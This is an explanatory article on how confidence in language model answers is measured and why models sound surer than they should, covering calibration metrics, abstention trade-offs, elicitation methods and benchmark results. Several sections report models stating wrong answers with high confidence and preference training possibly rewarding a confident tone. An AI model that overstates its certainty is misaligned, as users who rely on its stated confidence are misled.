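Language models can behave like Ben. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions. It compared the confidence the models expressed in words, converted to probabilities, with the agreement among ten sampled answers. With ten groups, the confidence expressed in words had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068) but the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147), because its resolution was only half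 as high. Most of its probabilities stayed close to the overall share of right answers, so they separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. The models date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Discrimination can be poor because the subject itself varies, even when the author judges it well. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) scored medical experts' probabilities for the signs of 27 diseases. For one circulation disorder in newborns, the experts' probabilities were reliable but rarely near 0 or 100%. The disorder looks different from one baby to the next, and the experts knew how much it varies.

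### What it costs to abstain

Discrimination matters most when someone uses confidence to decide which claims to withhold. If Ada withholds all her 60% claims, her false claims fall from four to one, but she also loses two of her six true claims. Ben has no basis for choosing which claims to withhold.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated this trade-off for a language model. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, made a quarter of them wrong, and gave each a confidence score. Right answers tended to score higher, but the scores overlapped enough that AUROC was 0.71. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining loss of right answers would come from weak discrimination. They made the simulated model abstain whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, and varied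 the threshold. Cutting errors from 25% of questions to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers.

Out of every 100 questions, the simulated model initially answers 75 correctly and 25 incorrectly. After the cut, it answers 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines 59. The 5% is a share of all questions. Of the 41 answers the model still gives, about 12% are wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls this second figure selective risk. Research on abstention often reports it together with coverage, the share of questions answered.

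If a user wanted only 5% of the given answers to be wrong, the model would have to discard far more of its right answers, roughly 97% under the distributions that Yona and colleagues chose. That figure depends heavily on how many wrong answers have very high confidence, which could easily differ in a real model.

Better discrimination, measured by AUROC, reduces the loss of right answers. Yona and colleagues put that loss at about 28% when AUROC is 0.85, and below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95. They also collected AUROC values from earlier studies of factual questions, and most were between 0.70 and 0.85. One study found an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Another found 0.68 to 0.72 for biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

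Yona and colleagues describe their simulated 0.71 as consistent with the average in the literature, but it is close to the bottom of their own range. Within that range, the 52% loss is therefore a pessimistic case and 28% an optimistic one, and neither was measured on a real model. The loss also depends on how many answers were initially wrong and how much the confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlap, which can differ between two models with the same AUROC. The simulation does show convincingly that good calibration alone doesn't keep the loss from abstention small.

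Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the right answers that remain against the errors that remain at each confidence threshold below which a model declines to answer. A company could then see how many right answers it would lose with a stricter threshold, and whether a new method separates right answers from wrong ones better or only makes the model refuse more often. Yona and colleagues prefer that models hedge uncertain answers rather than abstain.

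Refusals also complicate the other scores. In *Confidence Bench*, where each question has four options, ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better calibrated than they are.

### How each measure can mislead

ECE depends on how the checker groups the claims. Suppose an author gives 90% confidence to ten claims and 50% to ten others, and seven in each set are true. Stated confidence is off by 20 points in each set, so ECE is 0.20. If the checker puts all twenty claims into one group, average confidence and the share of true claims are both 70%, so ECE is 0. In real results from Ghosh and colleagues, the ECE of one confidence signal rose from 0.034 to 0.050 when they used 15 groups instead of 10. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) warns that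 the choice between versions of ECE can change which model ranks higher.

Small samples tend to make ECE too high. ECE ignores whether the share of true claims is above or below the stated confidence, so chance deviations in different groups don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated author who made five claims at 90% and five at 60% would get an ECE of about 0.14 on average, almost the same as Ada's 0.15. Her ten claims therefore give almost no evidence that she is miscalibrated. With 1,000 claims divided in the same way, a perfectly calibrated author would average about 0.014, so an ECE of 0.15 would be strong evidence of miscalibration.

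*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in simulations based on image classifiers. With 200 examples and 15 groups of equal width, ECE was typically large even though the simulated classifier was perfectly calibrated. Groups with equal numbers of examples gave less biased results.

Another solution is to avoid fixed groups. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) fits the reliability diagram with a curve that never falls as confidence increases. Parts of the curve away from the diagonal indicate miscalibration, and long flat stretches indicate weak discrimination. The method also splits the Brier score into three parts. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) cautions that the fitted curve can make results look too good on small samples.

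Whichever measure they use, researchers should show how much the score could vary by chance. In one common method, the bootstrap, they draw claims at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. They recalculate the score for thousands of such sets and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. This range shows chance variation, but as Roelofs and colleagues point out, resampling can't reveal a bias in the measure itself.

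The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Suppose a model answers 95% of some easy questions correctly and claims 100% confidence every time. Its Brier score is 0.05, far better than Ada's 0.225, although it is overconfident and has no discrimination. Comparing each score with its base uncertainty helps correct for this. The model's 0.05 is slightly worse than the 0.0475 it would get by always saying 95%, while Ada's 0.225 beats the 0.24 she would get by always saying 60%.

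A better Brier score therefore doesn't prove better calibration, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also notes. Even so, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score to measure calibration. They call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model they tested, although it was underconfident on all four question types.

The Brier score is also a weak test of very small probabilities. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance, an author who says 1% overstates the risk tenfold, but this worsens the expected score by less than 0.0001. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Even with the logarithmic score, a checker would need hundreds of similar claims to tell 0.1% from 1%.

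AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels. Ada would still get 17/24 if she replaced 90% and 60% with 20% and 10%, though readers would badly underestimate how likely her claims are to be true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment and want every benchmark to include a calibration score. Yona and colleagues want researchers to move away from ECE because it hides weak discrimination.

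Both sides have a point, since readers who take a percentage at face value need calibration, while readers who must choose which claims to verify need discrimination. If only one can be good, discrimination is usually more useful, because a reader with a record of past claims can correct the percentages. Authors and developers could avoid much of this dispute by publishing the confidence and outcome for every claim, so that anyone could calculate all these measures.

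### Claims without an answer key

All these scores require someone to decide whether each claim was true. That works for trivia and arithmetic, but not for "this policy was a mistake" or a page of medical advice that is partly right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that marking a long answer as right or wrong loses important detail, and that researchers have not yet agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for such text.

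When a claim can't be scored directly, its author can sometimes attach a forecast that can. For example, someone who thinks a new treatment is promising might add that they see a 70% chance that a trial with at least 500 patients will show a benefit by the end of 2028. A checker can score the forecast after that date, but it covers only part of what "promising" means. An author may also be well calibrated about trial results but poorly calibrated about broader judgements. Muehlhauser similarly doubted whether his skill at trivia carried over to research literature.

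Consistency checks can be done without knowing the right answer or waiting for an outcome. The probabilities that an author gives to a claim and to its opposite should add up to 100%, and a claim should never get a lower probability than the same claim with an extra condition. A checker can also compare stated confidence with choices. Ghosh and colleagues offered models one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. Under this scoring, answering is better than passing on average whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, and at 90% it earns an average of 0.7 points. Yet in 26.8% of the cases where a model had stated 90% or more, it passed on the same question. Either the stated confidence was too high or the model chose badly, and the check doesn't show which. Someone can also be consistently wrong, so consistency doesn't prove that stated confidence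 is accurate.

A third option is to ask experts to judge the claims later, when more evidence is available. They should not see the author's confidence, since it could influence their verdicts. Several reviewers are better than one, but they will disagree about some claims. Dropping those claims would remove many of the hardest cases and make the author look better. The score also measures agreement with experts, who may share the author's mistakes. The Unjournal likewise warns that expert ratings are not a ground truth about research quality.

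## How do you ask a model for its confidence, and how accurate is the answer?

Ada, the imaginary analyst, wrote a percentage next to each of her claims. Language models usually answer without one, so users and researchers have to ask for it or estimate it another way. The methods differ in how much computation and access to the model they need, and they can give very different figures for the same answer.

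### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence along with its answer. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) told models that they were answering trivia questions and added one sentence: "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100."

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote a fuller prompt for *Confidence Bench*. After a question and its four options, it tells the model to give the probability that its answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. It explains that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. The model has to reply in a fixed format with one letter and one number, such as A and 75, so that a program can read both.

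This method works with any chatbot and adds only a few tokens, because the model writes its answer and confidence number in the same response. A model that writes a chain of thought gives the number after both the reasoning and the answer, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes.

A user can also ask for the model's confidence in a second turn, after it has answered. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method in one test, which showed a model a question and an answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked only for the probability that the answer was correct. Asking in a second turn requires one more short reply, and the model has to process the earlier text again.

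A second turn also lets researchers ask about answers the model did not choose. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asks for the model's confidence in each of four options in turn. A good model should report low confidence in the three wrong options, and testing only the chosen answer can't show whether it does.

### Reading token probabilities

The other single-answer methods use the probabilities that the network computes for the next token. In one, the model judges its own answer. A researcher shows it the question and the proposed answer, say "Canberra", and asks whether the answer is true or false. A program then reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False" instead of the model's written reply. If "True" gets 85% and "False" 10%, the confidence, called P(True), is 85 / (85 + 10), or about 89%.

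For multiple-choice questions, a program can skip the self-judgement and read the probabilities of the option letters directly. Michael and colleagues restrict the calculation to those letters and rescale so that they add up to 1:

*P*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / Σ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the network's probability for letter *i*, and the sum runs over all the options. For a free-text answer, a program can average the log probabilities of the tokens, since multiplying the token probabilities would penalise long answers.

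Both methods depend on what the developer makes available. Michael and colleagues could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they assigned zero to any option letter outside those five. They got no token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 and no usable ones from DeepSeek's models.

Answer-token probabilities are also less informative after a chain of thought. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow. Its probability then mostly measures whether the model will repeat itself, rather than whether C is correct.

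### Sampling several answers

The usual way to estimate a model's intrinsic confidence is to sample its answer several times and measure how often the samples agree. This needs no special access to the model, but taking ten samples means generating nine more answers. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per question, that adds 18,000 tokens, while asking it to state a percentage adds perhaps ten.

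Counting agreement is easy when the answer is a letter or a number and harder when it is a sentence. Suppose ten samples on Australia's capital come out like this:

- "Canberra", twice
- "The capital is Canberra", twice
- "It's Canberra", twice
- "Sydney", three times
- "Melbourne", once

A program that compares exact wording would pick "Sydney" as the most common answer, at 30%, although six of the ten samples name Canberra. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning. A second model typically decides whether each of two answers implies the other, and puts them together if so. The program then calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups:

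*H* = −Σ *p*(*g*) ln *p*(*g*)

Here *p*(*g*) is the share of samples in group *g*. With groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, *H* is about 0.90. Without the grouping, *H* would be 1.56, which would make the model look much less settled than it is. *H* is 0 when all the samples mean the same thing and 2.30 when ten samples have ten different meanings. Because *H* isn't a probability, a user needs a record of past answers to know how often answers with an entropy of 0.90 are right.

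Sampling can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers to each trivia question from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. It reports an AUROC of 0.999 for what it calls self-consistency, which is the number of those ten answers that were correct. Calculating that number requires the answer key. Without the key, a user can calculate only how often the answers agree. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, agreement would be 100%, while the paper's measure would be 0. Agreement would do worse, though the paper doesn't show by how much.

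| Method | Access | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | Text only | A few tokens |
| Number in a second turn | Text only | One short reply |
| Probability of "True" | Token probabilities | One short extra run |
| Answer-token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost nothing |
| Agreement among ten samples | Text only | Nine full answers |
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | Text only | Nine full answers, plus comparisons of meaning |

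### The first studies, and what has changed

Four papers from 2022 and 2023 established most of these methods. They tested models that are now obsolete, so their figures are out of date, but later papers still build on their conclusions.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studied P(True) and also P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Kadavath et al. found that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers this way. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed that developers can train a model to state calibrated confidence.

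*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. According to *DirEAG* (2026), it found that models trained on human feedback could be better calibrated in the confidence they stated than in their token probabilities. But *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models were often overconfident, that the prompt made a large difference, and that no single method was best everywhere. It also found that more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

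Commercial developers have often restricted access to token probabilities. Even where these are available, chains of thought have made the probabilities of answer tokens hard to interpret. Asking the model to state a percentage is therefore often the only way to get its confidence without much extra computation.

Stated confidence isn't always a worse measure than token probability. Michael and colleagues compared the two on GPT-4o and two Llama models, all from 2024, and stated confidence had the lower ECE in most cases. The token probabilities were usually higher, though the chain-of-thought problem probably explains some of that. In Gemma 3 4B, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554, while the spread of probabilities over the first token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.701. The two findings are compatible because ECE measures calibration and AUROC measures discrimination.

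### Confidence Bench: 15 models and one person

ffrench-Constant and colleagues published *Confidence Bench* in July 2026. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that developers can't train on them. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table.
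- Precise mathematics, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Each of 15 models answered every question three times. As a baseline, the researchers used a guesser that picks an option at random and always states 25% confidence. Its expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

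The table below gives the average results. The last column shows the base uncertainty, which is the Brier score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
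| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
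| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top two models are level, and neither is distinguishable from the human tester, because their scores varied by 0.006 and 0.012 between runs, far more than the 0.002 that separates them from the person. More of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score comes from right answers. Its stated confidence scored only 0.040 better than giving the same confidence for every answer, compared with 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.103 for the human tester. By that measure and by ECE, the person judged their own answers best.

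Five models scored worse than the random baseline of 0.1875, but this comparison overstates how poorly they did. Uncertainty is highest near 50%, so it is easier to predict the results of a guesser who is right a quarter of the time than those of a model that is right 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored better than if they had always given their overall accuracy as their confidence, so their confidence carried some information. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than it would have with this constant answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse.

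Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was much worse calibrated. Its stated confidence was either about 25% or between 80% and 100% on nearly every question, and it was heavily overconfident about spatial reasoning and word lookup. It was one of Google's newest models in the test, so newer models aren't necessarily well calibrated.

The researchers varied how much GPT-5 reasoned while keeping the model the same. Raising the effort from low to standard improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.117, and high effort brought no further gain. The researchers conclude that larger models are better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. Most of their results fit this, but GPT-5 Mini and Nano both scored better than the full GPT-5 at low effort.

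### How a refusal affects the score

*Confidence Bench* counts a refusal or an unreadable reply as a random guess at 25% confidence, so each one has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. This worsens the average score of a model whose other answers average 0.12 and improves that of one whose other answers average 0.25.

GPT-5 Nano refused most often, on 18.7% of questions. Most refusals in the benchmark came from word lookup, and in most of those the model declined to reproduce text from a book because of copyright. These copyright refusals are not signs of uncertainty. Claude and Gemini 3.1 models almost never refused and gave a low percentage instead.

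### Limits of Confidence Bench

The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general. The paper's figures for this person are also inconsistent. Accuracy was 88% in mathematics, 92% in spatial reasoning, 56% in word lookup and 28% on unknowable facts, which averages to 66% over four equal categories, but the paper reports 70.5% overall.

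On the unknowable questions, the better models reported about 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as underconfidence. It may also mean that the answer options contained clues, in which case the questions weren't truly unknowable. Outsiders can't check this because the questions are private.

One person wrote all the questions, which are in English and multiple-choice with four options. Confidence is easier to state for these than for open-ended questions, because the prompt can give the chance that a pure guess is right. The test leaves out newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the table can't show which current model is best calibrated.

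### LifeEval: a test with known probabilities

A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right, which is one of the main difficulties in checking confidence. Michael and colleagues avoid it in their LifeEval test by using questions for which the true probability is known. In a typical question, they tell the model that an American man has lived to at least 25, ask at what age he will die, and then ask how sure the model is that its guess is within five years of the truth.

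If the model answers 78 with 35% confidence, the researchers use US government life tables to work out how many men who reach 25 die between 73 and 83. In general, for a guess *k*, a margin of *r* years, a minimum age *a* and a sex *s*:

*p*(*k*, *r* | *a*, *s*) = Σ *S*ᵢ(*a*, *s*) × *q*ᵢ(*s*), for *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*

Here *S*ᵢ is the probability that someone who has reached age *a* will live to age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the probability that a person aged *i* dies at that age. The researchers can compare the stated 35% directly with this figure. They change only the margin to make the question harder or easier.

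Researchers registered their plans in advance, then gave the test to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. The models were therefore much too sure on the hardest questions and not sure enough on the easiest. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

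The researchers measured how much each model's overconfidence rose as the questions got harder. A model that ignored difficulty would get a coefficient of about 1, and one that fully adjusted its confidence would get 0. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, got 0.996, so its confidence hardly moved. DeepSeek-R1 got 0.053. The five models classed as reasoning models averaged 0.168, and the other six averaged 0.732.

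Reasoning may not fully explain that gap. All five reasoning models came out in 2025, and five of the other six came out in 2024. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also came out in 2025 and scored 0.192, close to the reasoning models.

Some models may also have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' explanations for signs of this. They found strong evidence in about 71% of DeepSeek-R1's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and half of o3's. They found almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still did well, with a coefficient of 0.180, so memorisation can't explain the whole advantage either.

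Many of the figures also seemed to be rounded, the same way people round theirs. On LifeEval, 91% of the percentages from the non-reasoning models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from the reasoning models.

### Overconfident on average, but not everywhere

The same study included five other tests. Across all six, Michael and colleagues report average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Weighting the paper's results for each test by its number of questions gives 81% and 72%, but the gap is nine points either way.

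The average hides differences that are much larger than nine points. These figures are averages over the 11 models:

| Test | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 points |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% true | +17 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 points |
| Science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
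| Reading comprehension from the SAT | 82% | 94% | −12 points |

Models looked seriously overconfident on the first three tests and the opposite on the last two, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on which tests they used. Whether a test is hard also depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and stated 86% confidence, while o3 was right 97% of the time and stated 82%. The puzzle result is the least certain of the five, because the researchers kept only the questions that every model answered in a readable form, which left 86 of the original 230.

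### Small models that nearly always say 95% or more

Simply asking a small model for a percentage can produce almost no information. Cacioli put 524 trivia questions to seven instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) with 3 to 9 billion parameters. An average of 91.7% of the replies that a program could read gave a confidence of 95% or higher, and the lowest rate for any model was 72.4%. Yet the models were right only 59–76% of the time. Across more than 500 questions, two of them never gave a confidence below 50%.

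Relabelling the confidence scores can't fix this, because nearly all of them are the same. The AUROC values ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and any ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones came from the few replies with scores below the maximum.

Cacioli also tried verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models' ratings stopped clustering at the top of the scale, but five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right. This may be partly because the prompt told them to classify "the answer above" without explanation, but did not tell them to answer the question first. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether words work better than numbers.

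Six of the seven models date from 2024, and the seventh is a DeepSeek-R1 model built on one of them. Cacioli took the most probable token at each step, which removes the variation that sampling would add. Cacioli stresses that the ceiling effect is specific to this combination of models, prompt and task and may disappear with a better prompt. With a similar prompt, the effect also appeared in a newer small model, Gemma 3 4B from 2025, which gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of questions.

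### Newer models on Humanity's Last Exam

The largest public set of calibration figures for more recent models comes from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions with definite answers. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and another model marks the answer. Scale Labs reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, so large gaps count for more.

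The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results as of May 2026, and an earlier version adds two older models from that February. The last column here shows the error each model would get if it claimed 100% confidence on every question.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
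| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |

By autumn 2026, the best accuracy on the leaderboard had risen to 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39. A model with that accuracy would have the same error if it gave 94% as its confidence on every question. The second-place entry had an accuracy of 46.5%, almost exactly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but was far better calibrated, with an error of 20. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an accuracy of 46.1% but no calibration figure.

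The errors have fallen since the exam first appeared, when they were above 80 and accuracy was below 10%. Some of that fall comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that always claims 95% confidence has an error of 90 when it is right 5% of the time and 45 when it is right half the time. Progress has been uneven. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an error of 50, but another already had 34, lower than the current leader's 39.

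Wrong answer keys make the models look worse than they are, because a model that is rightly sure of its answer is counted as overconfident. The encyclopedia article cites an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The organisers have since released a corrected version of the test, which they update continually.

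### How much depends on the task and the prompt

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came top of *Confidence Bench*, with calibration errors of 7 and 9 points. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, their errors were 46 and 51 points. The benchmarks calculate calibration error slightly differently, since one squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but that can't explain most of a difference this large.

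The choice of questions probably explains the difference between the two benchmarks' results. Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* could submit a question only if several leading models had failed it, which favours questions that seem answerable to a model but aren't. *Confidence Bench* includes questions that no one could expect to answer, and its prompt specifies what number to give when guessing. A model can do well on those questions by recognising their type, even if it can't estimate precisely how likely a particular calculation is to be wrong.

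Michael and colleagues isolate the task's effect on calibration more cleanly, because they used almost identical prompts for their science, reading and logic tests. Claude Sonnet 4 was 16 points underconfident on reading comprehension and 26 points overconfident on the logic puzzles, so changing the task shifted the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by 42 points.

The effect of the prompt is harder to isolate. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the small models that gave a confidence of 95% or more on most trivia questions under Cacioli's one-sentence prompt. When Michael and colleagues asked it to reason first and give an honest estimate, its average confidence was 86% on true-or-false trivia and 60% on LifeEval. The questions also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the prompt. The lower figure on LifeEval wasn't much more useful either, because the model hardly adjusted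 its confidence to the difficulty of the question (its coefficient was 0.941).

The tone of a prompt can also raise a model's stated confidence without making it follow the model's token probabilities any better, according to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026). Asking the model to report its internal probabilities doesn't solve this by itself.

Studies also disagree about reasoning because they measure different behaviour. In both *Confidence Bench* and LifeEval, more reasoning was associated with more accurate stated confidence. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test with unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer. A model may well give a sensible confidence percentage when asked and still attempt a question it should have declined.

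Comparisons between models and people are at an earlier stage. Don Moore has asked both to guess how others answered survey questions, then to estimate their own and others' performance. This separates three errors that a single confidence question mixes up or leaves out: overrating one's own score, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure of an estimate. The Social Science Prediction Platform is accepting forecasts of the results on its page *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* until 30 November 2026.

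A published calibration score is a poor substitute for testing a model's percentages on the user's own questions. A company that uses a model to answer questions about contracts, for example, should collect a few hundred of the model's answers about real contracts, with the exact prompt it plans to use, and check how often the answers marked 90% are right. It would have to repeat the check whenever the developer replaces the model.

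## Why do models sound surer than they should?

On LifeEval's hardest questions and on *Humanity's Last Exam*, models' stated confidence was far higher than their accuracy justified. A model can sound too sure because it guesses when it should decline to answer, or because it states a doubtful answer without hedging. Training and the tests developers use to compare models can encourage both habits. Most of the evidence concerns guessing, and the confident tone is harder to explain.

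### Pre-training on text that shows little doubt

Encyclopedias and textbooks mostly state facts without hedging. Their writers look up what they don't know or leave it out, so the text shows little of their doubt. A network that learns to predict such text will probably use the same tone for facts it never learned. This is an inference from how pre-training works, not an experimental result.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger argument about guessing by showing that a network would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. Four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, wrote the paper. They use the common term "hallucination" for a plausible false statement. Their main example is birthdays, because nothing else about a person predicts the date.

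After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", text nearly always continues with a date. If the training data didn't include his birthday, the network can do no better than give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, which is well calibrated. But the program has to pick one token at a time, so the reader sees a single date stated as fact, without the probabilities that showed the uncertainty. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for this birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

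Their proof compares writing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods. A checker can use the network to sort the pile by labelling a statement true whenever the network gives it more than a certain probability. For any network:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − *v*/*e* − *δ*

Here *v* is the number of valid responses to a question and *e* is the number of false ones. For a birthday, *v* is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and *e* is 364, so *v*/*e* is tiny. The last term, *δ*, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It should be small after pre-training, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the network's probabilities would predict the training text better, and training would normally have made that improvement already. For birthdays the network has never seen, sorting is no better than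 chance, so the sorting error is 50% and the error rate is close to 100%.

For facts like these, a network's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Following an idea from Alan Turing, that share estimates how often the next fact will be one the network has never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the network should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the full formula gives a minimum of 18%. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

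Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the network would learn how often people say it, and people say it about gaps in their own knowledge, not the network's.

The proof covers a network straight after pre-training, and it doesn't explain every kind of error. For example, it doesn't explain why models often invent references, since most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues stress that later training could in principle remove these errors. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates.

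Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, told IBM's news site, Think, that developers could change pre-training itself to penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. He warned that this might make models worse overall, because nobody fully understands why the current method works so well.

### Preference training

After pre-training, developers train the language model to produce answers people prefer. A rater who can't check an answer may judge it partly by how sure it sounds. The model that predicts raters' preferences would then score confident wording higher, and the language model would learn to use it. This could explain models' confident tone as well as their guessing.

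Some evidence suggests that training after pre-training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, can worsen miscalibration. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites two earlier studies for this finding, one of them by Leng et al. (2025).

Kalai and colleagues reprint an older and better-known piece of evidence, a pair of graphs from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The graphs show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but less so after reinforcement learning.

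These graphs don't prove that preference training makes models overconfident, though people often cite them as proof. They come from one obsolete model, and they measure the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D, not the confidence it states. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that stated confidence could be better calibrated than such probabilities.

Making fewer false statements may also require some loss of calibration, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, points out. A model that declines to give an unknown birthday is more honest, but it is worse calibrated in the sense of matching its training text, where a date would have followed.

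### Rewards for right answers only

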